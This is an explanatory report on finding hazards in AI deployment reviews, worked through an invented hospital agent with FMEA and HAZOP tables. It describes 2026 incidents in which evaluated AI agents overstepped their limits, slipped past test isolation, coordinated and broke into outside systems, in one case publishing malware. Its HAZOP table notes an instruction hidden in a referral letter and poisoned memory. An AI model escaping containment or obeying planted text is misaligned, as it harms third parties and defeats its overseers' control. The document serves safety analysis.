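# Identifying hazards in AI deployment risk reviews, including latent and stored ones

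## What a deployment risk review does and the terms it uses

An organisation holds a deployment risk review before and during its use of an AI system to decide whether to approve, restrict, delay or reject the system. The reviewers list the ways the system could lead to harm, judge how likely and serious each is, and decide what safeguards to require. A hospital might hold one review before a language model starts drafting letters to patients, and another when the model gains access to test results.

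Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices used this procedure first, and AI reviews borrow much of their vocabulary. The procedure and vocabulary fit AI imperfectly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that standards bodies developed most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived.

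### The stages of a review

The general process comes from *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, a standard from ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies. ISO is drafting a third edition to replace it. Ziosi and colleagues keep the standard's broad structure and divide the process into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

During planning, the organisation states what the system is for, where its boundary lies, who could be affected and how much risk it will accept. The acceptable risk can be a number. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues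 note that such a threshold is a proxy for risk, because it is based on what a model can do rather than how likely anyone is to come to harm.

During identification, the reviewers look for sources of risk, the events that could set them off, the controls already in place and the possible consequences. In analysis they estimate likelihood and severity. In evaluation they compare those estimates with the criteria from planning, and in mitigation they reduce any risk that doesn't meet the criteria until it does.

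The names vary between documents, and two of the differences can mislead. ISO calls the last stage "treatment", which is broader than mitigation because it includes sharing a risk or knowingly retaining it. A hospital that insures itself against a data breach has treated the risk in ISO's sense but has not mitigated it, because its patients' records are as exposed as before. The other difference is in the scope of "risk analysis". In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards and usually cited as Guide 51, the term covers identifying hazards as well as estimating risk. The draft European standard for providers of AI systems, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), groups them the same way. The draft may still change, as its German public enquiry runs until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

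### What happens to a hazard that nobody lists

Each stage uses the output of the one before. Suppose reviewers forget to list the database where an AI system stores old conversations. During analysis, they would not estimate the likelihood of any risk from it. During evaluation, they would have no estimate to compare with the criteria, so nobody would propose a shorter retention period or a test of who can access the database. Its existing access controls would also go unexamined under the NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales, which begins assessing existing controls once a risk has been identified. The finished report would look the same as one for a system with no such database.

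Mistakes at other stages are easier to catch than a missed hazard, which leaves no entry to review. If an analyst sets a likelihood far too low, a colleague can see the figure in the record and dispute it. Mistakes in screening, the decision to drop an identified hazard from further analysis by a stated rule, can also be caught because the hazard stays in the hazard log. The log records every identified hazard with its status, its owner and the reason for each decision about it, so someone can reopen an entry later. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar record, the risk register, and say it should document the scope, the assumptions, the methods of identification and every later change.

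An omitted hazard can still be added later. ISO describes the process as iterative in practice, even if the diagrams suggest otherwise, and asks for monitoring at every stage. Several techniques also cover both identification and analysis, so an analyst studying one hazard may well find another. In all of these cases, repairing the omission means going back to identification and adding the missing hazard. Careful estimation or generous mitigation of the other hazards will not repair it, except by luck. Somebody also has to notice the omission, which is hard when the monitoring itself was designed around the original list. ISO/IEC Guide 51 includes this limit in the meaning of "safe", which it gives as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm" rather than from all hazards, as the public often understands the word.

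Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They cover less systematically how it is configured and where it is used. This gap matters particularly to organisations that deploy someone else's model. For example, if a hospital simply adopts its supplier's list of hazards, the list will probably not cover the hospital's own logs.

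### An invented hospital deployment

The hospital group described here and all its numbers are invented. The group runs a general-purpose model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps using software tools. The agent searches patient records, drafts letters, runs code and keeps notes for itself between sessions. The group also reserves computing capacity so that many copies of the agent can work at once.

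| Invented hospital group | Base figure |
|---|---|
| Patient records the agent can search | 2 million |
| Staff conversations with the agent per day | 50,000 |
| Days the group keeps each conversation log | 730 |
| Conversations in store (50,000 × 730) | 36.5 million |
| Agents the reserved compute can run at once | 1,600 |
| Agents running in normal use | 480 |

The store takes two years to fill. After that, daily deletions match daily additions, and the total stays at 36.5 million as long as usage and retention stay the same. Normal use takes up 30% of the reserved compute, which leaves room for another 1,120 agents.

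### Harm, hazard, risk, failure mode and barrier

ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to the health of people, or damage to property or the environment. Here the term also covers damage to institutions, because an AI system that slowly corrupts a hospital's records may injure no identifiable person for months. Some harm is a downstream effect, a consequence that appears after or outside the system's immediate output. For example, a family doctor might copy a wrong line from one of the agent's letters into another record, and a third clinic might act on it.

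A hazard is a potential source of harm. OPSS, the UK's product-safety office, notes that this definition is wide and covers products, substances, processes and premises. A hazard can be dormant, like high voltage behind a locked panel.

Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It leaves open how to combine them, so multiplication is only one option. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting that harm. For a letter from the invented hospital that states a wrong dose, exposure depends on how many patients receive letters about medication, the event is the wrong figure getting into a letter, and avoidance depends on a pharmacist or the patient spotting it. ISO 31000 defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes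 unexpectedly good outcomes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives both definitions and a third, the possibility that an undesired event will occur, which is the one it uses. Guide 51's definition is the most useful for a review concerned with people getting hurt, so "risk" has that meaning here.

A failure mode is a way in which a component or function can fail to do what it should. For example, the invented agent's search tool might return the record of a different patient with the same name. Failure modes and hazards only partly overlap. If the letter-drafting tool times out and a secretary types the letter instead, the tool has failed but caused no harm worth recording. Harm that occurs without any component failing is more troublesome. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual of a hazard-analysis method for complex systems, describes a car-rental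 company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars were on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as designed, so a search for failed components would have found nothing.

A barrier is a safeguard that stands between a hazard and the people or things it could harm, such as the clinician who reads each of the agent's letters before it goes out. ISO's nearest term, "control", is broader and covers any measure that maintains or modifies risk, including policies. ISO notes that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. This caution applies more strongly to AI, where many controls are recent and Ziosi and colleagues find that some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.

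### Two meanings of "hazard"

Leveson and Thomas, who teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), use "hazard" in a narrower sense. They define it as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions and that the designers want to prevent. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" counts as a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" does not, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful, even though flying could arguably lead to a loss.

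The invented hospital has a database of old conversations. A reviewer using Guide 51 lists the database itself as a hazard, because it is a potential source of harm however well the hospital guards it. A reviewer using STPA cannot do that, because the hospital needs some of these records, for instance to investigate complaints, so holding them is a normal state of the system. This reviewer lists only "records kept longer than needed and open to access".

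Both entries are useful, the STPA entry because it translates directly into a requirement. Leveson and Thomas derive safety constraints by inverting the hazard, so here the system must delete records once they are no longer needed and keep outsiders from accessing them until then. But this entry doesn't account for the amount of data, and its wording would be the same for 500 stored conversations as for 36.5 million. Listing the database itself prompts a reviewer to ask how much data it holds and of what kind. The drawback is a long list full of items nobody can eliminate, whereas Leveson and Thomas advise stopping at about seven to ten system-level hazards.

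The two definitions differ partly in terminology. Guide 51 has a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and the STPA entry is closer to that than to Guide 51's "hazard". Some definitions cover both. ERA's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, uses the definition from ISO 45001, the standard for health and safety at work, which has a note that covers both sources of harm and circumstances with the potential for exposure. Two people in the same review can easily mean different things by "hazard". In this report, the word means a source of harm unless STPA is named, in which case it means a system state.

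### Latent hazards, stored hazards and latent failures

A latent hazard is a condition that is already present in a system but does no visible harm until another event activates it. Suppose the invented hospital once ran a trial that let the agent write to the prescribing system, and nobody withdrew the permission afterwards. No current task uses the permission, and the agent behaves well for months. Then someone gives it a task in which changing a prescription looks like a reasonable step.

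A stored hazard is a latent hazard that consists of a quantity of data, instructions, knowledge or compute, and whose possible harm depends on the amount and kind held. The 36.5 million conversations are an example. If the hospital cut retention from 730 days to 365, the store would fall to 18.25 million conversations, and so would the most a thief could take. The leftover permission is not a stored hazard, because it has no quantity to reduce.

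ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, gives incorrect information as an example of a hazard, alongside electrical and thermal energy. The Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* reports that this example often confuses device makers, since information cannot injure anyone directly. Stored data likewise causes harm only after some event, called the release mechanism: a breach, a retrieval, a change of access, or a new capability that makes old material usable in a new way.

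"Stored hazard" is a term of convenience. ISO 31000 defines eight terms and Guide 51 defines sixteen, but neither list includes "stored hazard", "latent hazard" or "latent failure". The term does follow normal usage, since the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes in its vocabulary that "hazard" can take a qualifier for its origin or the expected harm, as in "electric shock hazard".

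A latent failure is a failure in a safeguard that goes unnoticed because the safeguard has not yet been needed. Suppose the invented hospital has an alarm that should alert its security team when any account exports an unusual number of conversations, and that the alarm stopped sending messages when the IT department replaced the mail server. Nobody has noticed, because nobody has tried a large export since. The broken alarm is not itself a source of harm, and it would hardly matter if the database were empty. But the database holds 36.5 million conversations, and a theft that the team should have caught on the first afternoon could go on for weeks.

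## Setting the boundary of the review

Before listing hazards, the organisation decides where to look for them. Ziosi and colleagues describe this step as settling which assets, processes and activities the review covers. If the organisation forgets a supplier or a life stage, the hazard log will miss every hazard associated with it, not just one. Each exclusion also depends on an assumption, for example that a test machine has no internet connection. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that assumptions of this kind were false, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

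### What the main instruments ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One of the framework's four functions, Map, deals with context. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise the framework, organisations should specify why they are developing the system, its features and requirements, its stakeholders and the relevant settings. They should also trace its impacts on individuals, communities and society. Map also covers third-party software and data, and under it organisations should document their assumptions about the system's purposes and uses.

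Article 9 of the EU AI Act imposes a legal duty that is narrow in some respects. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose, and evaluate the risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design, development or technical information, and it normally falls on the provider rather than on a user such as a hospital. The Act also excludes most research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 9 without considering what its model might do during a test.

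ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment, which examines how an AI system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society. Assessors who start from the people affected tend to set a wider boundary than those who start from a diagram of components.

All three leave the detailed choices to the reviewers. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on drawing a boundary around a system built from several vendors' parts, and most systems that hospitals buy are built this way.

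### Model, system and use

A developer that reviews only the model can run the same tests on every version and compare the results, and one set of tests serves thousands of customers. But a model's behaviour depends heavily on what surrounds it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during one cybersecurity test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and control software of the public ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own measurement on a single test, but the difference is large enough that reviewers who test only the product could miss dangers in the bare model that researchers use in-house, and those who test only the bare model may overestimate the danger from the product. For a hospital, reviewing the whole system is the sensible choice because the hospital picks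 the tools, permissions and records and cannot retrain the model.

The reviewers also have to decide which uses to cover. Intended use is what the organisation says the system is for. Foreseeable misuse is a departure from that purpose that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour, and unintended use covers departures that nobody planned for. In the invented hospital, drafting a clinic letter is an intended use, and a clerk looking up a neighbour's record is foreseeable misuse. If a ward manager starts relying on the agent's private notes as a handover between shifts, that is an unintended use, which may be harmless as long as the notes are correct.

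If a review covers only intended uses, the list is finite and reviewers can test each item against a known right answer, but people also use systems in ways that aren't on the list. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's capabilities vary with its prompts and tools. A workable compromise is to cover the intended uses fully, then ask, for each staff role, what someone in that job might be tempted to do with their access to the system. This will miss some uses, but it is far better than reviewing only the intended ones.

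### Suppliers, affected people and time

A review that leaves suppliers out can miss hazards where products connect, because each party may believe the other is checking. There are still decent reasons to leave them out, since a hospital cannot inspect its supplier's code or interview its engineers, and a contract already sets out who is responsible for what. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standardised way to list a system's dependencies, or who is responsible at each interface, when setting the scope. The German and Italian cybersecurity agencies have proposed an inventory of this sort, called an "AI bill of materials". Even without one, a hospital can list every connection its agent has, what data crosses it and who would notice if it stopped working as described.

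Affected people raise a similar problem, since users are the easiest to consult and the harm often falls on someone else. IEEE 7010, an engineering standard on well-being that Ziosi and colleagues cite, recommends including people affected indirectly as well as directly. Its list for self-driving cars includes drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Consulting that many groups can keep a review from finishing, and Ziosi and colleagues concede that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused. For the invented hospital, a shorter list would be enough: patients, their families, staff, and the outside clinicians who act on the letters.

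Reviewers can also undercount users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company's filters, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not cover its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Reviewers who list only customers as users would have no reason to ask about contractors.

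The time horizon should be at least as long as the slowest process in the system takes to level off, even if the reviewers say much less about the later months. Of the boundary choices, too short a horizon most easily distorts the numbers. In the invented hospital, the conversation store takes two years to fill. Reviewers who look 180 days ahead would see at most 9 million conversations (50,000 × 180), about a quarter of the eventual 36.5 million. A short horizon does have advantages, because forecasts about AI go out of date quickly and reviewers can check a six-month prediction while they still remember making it.

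### Which life stages count

Most reviews concentrate on release because that is when the public first encounters the system and managers have a definite point at which to approve or reject it. Systems change from day to day during training and testing, and a full review of every experimental version would stop the work. Developers' policies have followed this logic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally, but it covers internal deployments only "in some cases", for risks from a model circumventing oversight.

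The argument for including internal use in the review is that it has already revealed hazards. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model OpenAI had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and restored it after building new tests from those failures and adding monitoring. The internal users were exposed to the hazard even though the model had not been released to the public.

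Retirement matters because stored material outlives the system. If the invented hospital switches its agent off, 36.5 million conversations remain that day. If deletions continue on schedule, 18.25 million remain a year later, and the last are deleted after 730 days. A review that ends at switch-off would leave nobody responsible for these conversations.

### Two sets of evaluations that reached real systems

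In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It reduced the safeguards to measure everything the models could do, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got past both restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, between 11 and 13 July, into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

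OpenAI had tested and validated the test environment, so it had examined the isolation. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that blocking direct internet access was not enough while agents could reach shared services that offered an indirect route. The weak assumption was that an agent with no direct connection was isolated. The shared services were part of the system whether or not anyone had included them in the review's boundary. OpenAI also expected the agents to work separately, and assessing one agent at a time would reveal little about how hundreds behave when they pool their discoveries.

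The label "not yet deployed" had an even larger effect. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review that began at release would never have covered it. OpenAI was not applying its production safeguards or its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its methods with the hindsight of this incident.

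Staff had also seen evidence against the isolation assumption well before July. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders to an alert linked unusual network activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI is still reviewing why, so any diagnosis is provisional, but if the assumption had been written down with a named owner, the team in May would at least have had someone to tell.

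OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the earliest in April, a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation, and three organisations were affected in total. The tests took place in the environment of an evaluation partner, Irregular, and the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, internet access was available, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment to reach it.

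The false assumption here was at the point where supplier and customer connected, and neither knew about it. Checking results afterwards would have been a poor way to find it, because a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs in 141,006. Testing the connection before the first run would have taken much less work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its wider security effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

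Anthropic's account of the cause has changed, which affects where the boundary should go. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. By the end of August it also named two alignment problems: the models explained away signs that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm for a narrow task. In a later assessment it wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A review of the test environment would have been enough if the first account had been complete. Given the later accounts, reviewers also need to examine how the model behaves when its environment differs from what it was told.

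In a harsher follow-up letter to Anthropic, which it published, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complains that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic describes its review as proactive, and Anthropic did find the incidents before the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. But the review began two days after another company's disclosure, which supports the complaint about detection.

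Nobody was misusing the models in either case. The testers set a task, and the models went beyond it. A review organised around user misuse has no place to record this. Its list of affected people for an internal test would probably have been empty, even though outside organisations were harmed. One of the Claude models published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had never targeted.

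### What the developers have changed since

Both companies now treat testing as needing its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company to strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) for models at or above the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. It also plans alignment evaluations for models it uses only internally. For Astra, a more capable model, it has added a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, so one decision point now comes well before release.

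Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the test environment off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that cannot finish a task as intended often look for another way. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the 898 tasks in its test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

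Anthropic recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, a model can still follow the instruction, but the statement is false and may mislead the model about where it is. The same applies to people reading a scope document.

These are the developers' own descriptions of their changes. METR's investigators say their review excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, but not that the new controls work.

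### The objection that a review cannot cover everything

A reviewer might reasonably reply that these incidents don't mean a review should include everything. The work grows faster than the number of components, because hazards also arise between components. Going from seven components to fourteen raises the number of possible pairs from 21 to 91. A hospital that tried to examine its supplier's training data, every connected product and every clinic that receives a letter would either never finish or spend only a few minutes on each item. Such a cursory review is arguably worse than openly excluding some items, because the report would look complete.

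This objection is right that a review needs limits. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future standards set criteria for which risks fall within scope, and suggests plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. Measurability seems a risky criterion at this stage. Before July 2026, few people had a way to measure agents organising themselves across separate tests, and a review limited to measurable risks would have excluded that one.

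It is better to record each exclusion together with the assumption that makes it acceptable. This adds little work and lets others dispute the assumption. A written assumption can still be false, as was the one Anthropic included in its instructions to the model. Each entry therefore also needs a test that could prove the assumption wrong and a person who will be told if the assumption fails. Some assumptions will still go unrecorded because nobody realises they are making them. Asking what must be true for an exclusion to be safe reveals some of these, but not all.

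### A scope statement for the invented hospital

The invented hospital's review covers the agent as a working system: the model as supplied, its tools and permissions, its notes, the conversation logs and the reserved compute. The reviewers consider intended uses and foreseeable misuse by staff, as well as patients, families, staff and outside clinicians. The review covers the period from the first internal trial to 730 days after switch-off, when the last log expires. The reviewers exclude three things.

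| Excluded | Assumption | Test before approval | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the supplier trained the model (what the model knows and does stays in scope) | The supplier gives notice of any change, and the hospital can keep the reviewed version until it has examined the new one | Confirm both terms in the contract, and compare the version in use with the version reviewed | Procurement lead |
| The prescribing system | The agent cannot write to it | Try to change a dummy patient's prescription from the agent's own account | Chief pharmacist |
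| The environment where staff try out new versions | It holds only made-up patients and has no route, direct or indirect, to live records or the internet | Try to reach both from inside, including through shared services, and search for real patient numbers | Head of IT security |

The prescribing test shows why the third column is useful. If the write permission from the hospital's old trial is still active, the dummy prescription will change. The exclusion then fails, and the prescribing system stays in the review until someone withdraws the permission and repeats the test.

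## Examining parts and data flows with FMEA and HAZOP

Once the reviewers have agreed on the boundary, they can look for hazards inside it piece by piece, using two methods from older industries. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the system's functions and work out how each could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they follow what flows through the system and work out how each flow could deviate from what the designers intended. Many of these failures and deviations will be harmless, and the reviewers enter only those that could contribute to harm in the hazard log.

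### How an FMEA works

The US armed forces set out the FMEA procedure in 1949. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, car makers adopted it in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too.

The team first lists what each part of the system should do, then how it could fail. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the usual types of failure mode: a part can stop working, degrade, work intermittently, perform only some of its function, or do something unintended. In the invented hospital, the agent's record search could return nothing, slow down over several months, fail on busy mornings, find only recent records, or return the wrong patient.

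The team then looks for the cause of each failure mode one level down in the system and for its effect one level up. If the search returns the wrong patient, the cause might be that the tool matches on name instead of hospital number, and the effect might be a letter that lists someone else's medicines.

Finally, the team gives each entry three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the cause is. Detection is how likely existing checks are to miss the failure, from 1 (almost certain to catch it) to 10 (almost certain to miss it). The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000, and traditionally deals with the highest numbers first.

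Here are three entries for the invented hospital, with invented scores:

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patient records | Returns another patient with the same name | The tool matches on name only | A letter lists the wrong medicines | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Draft letters | Prints the clinic's old phone number | Nobody updated the template | Patients ring the wrong number | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
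| Warn the security team about large exports | Sends no message | The new mail server rejects the alarm's messages | A theft of conversations continues for weeks | 7 | 3 | 10 | 210 |

The alarm gets the worst possible detection score because its failure is latent. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, calls this a hidden failure and compares it to a flat spare tyre. Some FMEA worksheets have a column for how long a failure could stay hidden, from seconds for a fault that a computer reports automatically to two years for one that only an overhaul would find. That column is worth adding to an AI review, where the entry for the hospital's alarm would be "until someone tests it".

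An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time and assumes everything else is working normally. This can mislead a team reviewing many copies of one model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. If one of the hospital's 480 active agents misreads a new form, the others may well misread it too, so an effect column that describes only one wrong letter would understate the problem.

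### Why two very different failures can both score 90

In the table, the letter with the wrong medicines and the letter with the old phone number both score 90, even though the first could kill a patient and the second only wastes a phone call. There are 21 combinations of scores that multiply to 90, and their severities range from 1 to 10.

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad, and also lets a good detection score offset a very severe effect.

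*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) includes an example worksheet for a self-driving factory vehicle. An attack on the vehicle's sensors, which could stop it from detecting a real obstacle, gets the maximum severity of 10 but the lowest RPN on the sheet, 160 (10 × 2 × 8). A planning failure that leads to slow routes and erratic movements scores 168 (7 × 4 × 6), so a team working from the highest RPN to the lowest would deal with the attack last.

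Car makers already had a partial remedy, a rule that any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN. In 2019 the American and German industry groups, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with a table of "action priorities". According to Quality Digest, the table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority the team must find a suitable action or improve the controls, and for a medium priority it should, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*. SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its FMEA standard, J1739.

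For an AI review, sorting by severity is an improvement, but giving detection the least weight can leave latent failures too low on the list. The broken alarm would fall below the wrong-medicines letter, and perhaps well down a long list, even though a detection score of 10 is the best clue on the sheet to a latent failure. The hospital could keep all three scores without multiplying them, sort by severity, and separately pull out every entry with a detection score of 9 or 10.

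None of this makes the scores reliable. Many staff who ran FMEAs in UK hospitals under the Safer Patients Initiative, an improvement programme, had concerns about the method's reliability or validity. Occurrence is particularly hard to score for a new AI system because it has no record of past failures to count.

### How a HAZOP works

HAZOP grew out of a 1963 study at the British chemical company ICI, in which three people spent three days a week for four months examining the design of a new phenol plant.

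The team divides the system into sections called nodes, each small enough to discuss as a whole, and writes down each node's design intent, which is what should happen there, how much, when and to what. It then combines each guide word from a standard list with each property of the flow, such as its amount or timing. In a chemical plant, for example, combining "more" with "temperature" gives "the temperature is too high". For each combination that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether to do anything more.

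The usual guide words include "no", "more", "less", "as well as" (something extra happens), "reverse" and "other than" (something different happens instead). Teams add "early" and "late" where timing matters. The words are deliberately plain and make people consider deviations that sound silly at first, such as liquid flowing backwards through a pipe.

A HAZOP normally needs a group of at least five people. The leader should be independent of the designers, and a separate person should take notes. A medium-sized chemical plant can need about 40 meetings, but the invented hospital's system is much smaller. If the team divides it into eight nodes and applies eight guide words to four properties (amount, content, timing and destination), there are at most 256 combinations. At three minutes each, these would take just under 13 hours, and less once the team skips the combinations that make no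 sense.

### A worked node: notes written to memory

In the invented hospital, the design intent for this node is that when a conversation leaves work unfinished, the agent writes one note of at most 100 words, bases it only on the patient's record or what staff said, and files it under the right patient before the session closes. The memory service should delete the note after 30 days. About one conversation in ten produces a note, so the agent writes 5,000 notes a day and the memory service stores 150,000 at a time.

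The last column marks deviations that cause no harm until a later event, such as another session reading the note.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Harm only later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent saves no note | The memory service is down | Staff redo the work by hand that day | Error message | No |
| More | The agent writes a note after every conversation, 50,000 a day | Someone changed its instructions | The store grows to 1.5 million notes, and a breach exposes more patients | None | **Yes** |
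| Less | "Stop warfarin until Tuesday" becomes "stop warfarin" | The word limit cuts the sentence short | A later letter tells the patient to stay off a blood thinner | A clinician reads the letter | **Yes** |
| As well as | The note includes an instruction hidden in a referral letter | The agent treats text it has read as an order | Later sessions follow the instruction | None | **Yes** |
| Reverse | The agent deletes an old note instead of adding a new one | It misunderstands "clear this up" | Nobody chases an outstanding referral | None | **Yes** |
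| Other than | The agent files the note under a different patient | Two patients have the same name | A later letter mentions the wrong illness | A clinician reads the letter | **Yes** |
| Early | The agent saves the note before a clinician corrects the dose | The system saves automatically | The letter is right, but the wrong dose stays in memory | None | **Yes** |
| Late | The note arrives after a colleague has opened the next session | A queue at a busy time | Two people order the same test that afternoon | None | No |

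Six of the eight deviations cause harm only later. An operator in a chemical plant can often see straight away from a gauge that a flow is too high, but a bad note looks like any other note, and the session that created it may end normally.

The safeguards column is the most useful part of the exercise. The hospital's main safeguard is the clinician who reads every letter, but that clinician never sees the notes. This safeguard helps in two rows, and only if the clinician spots the mistake weeks later without knowing where it came from. Storing each note's source with it, and having the agent check the patient's current record before using a dose from memory, may work better than showing each note to the staff member before the session closes. At 5,000 notes a day, staff would soon start clicking "approve" without reading.

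Pan and colleagues make similar recommendations using FMEA. Their table of AI failure modes includes poisoned and "zombie" memory, whose warning signs are outdated notes that the agent keeps using and unsupported claims that keep coming back. They suggest filtering what enters memory, letting old entries expire, blocking entries that contradict others, and tracking deletions.

The table shows one deviation for each guide word, but a full study would apply the words to every property. For example, applying "late" to deletion gives notes that are kept longer than 30 days. If deletion stopped working, 1.825 million notes would accumulate in a year, about twelve times the intended number, and nobody using the agent would notice a difference.

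### Checklists and what-if reviews

A checklist takes much less work. Koessler and Schuett describe checklists as standardised lists of open or closed questions, and recommend them mainly for delegating routine decisions to people outside a central risk team. Ward staff who want to add a letter template could answer ten questions in a few minutes. But somebody has to think of a hazard before it can go on the list, so a checklist is a poor way to find hazards that are new to the organisation.

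In a structured what-if review, a group goes through the whole system, or large pieces of it, with prompts such as "what if the supplier changes the model on a Friday night?" or "what if a patient's letter contains instructions for the agent?" The review may take only an afternoon. The results depend heavily on who takes part, and the group can easily miss a node that draws little attention, such as the notes, because nobody has to examine each node in turn.

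The invented hospital could reasonably use a what-if review for the whole system, HAZOP for the nodes that store data or send it across a boundary, and FMEA for its tools and safeguards. Checklists would then cover small changes. Using several methods also guards against relying too much on any one. Healthcare research has found that FMEA and what-if reviews have limited validity when used alone, and that problems with scope and organisational boundaries are a major reason.

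### What happened when people tried them on AI

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers introduced FMEA and STPA, the control-based method from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked how participants might use them. Participants liked the structure but doubted they could find every failure mode, and several thought their companies lacked the time, skills and incentives to do the work properly. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

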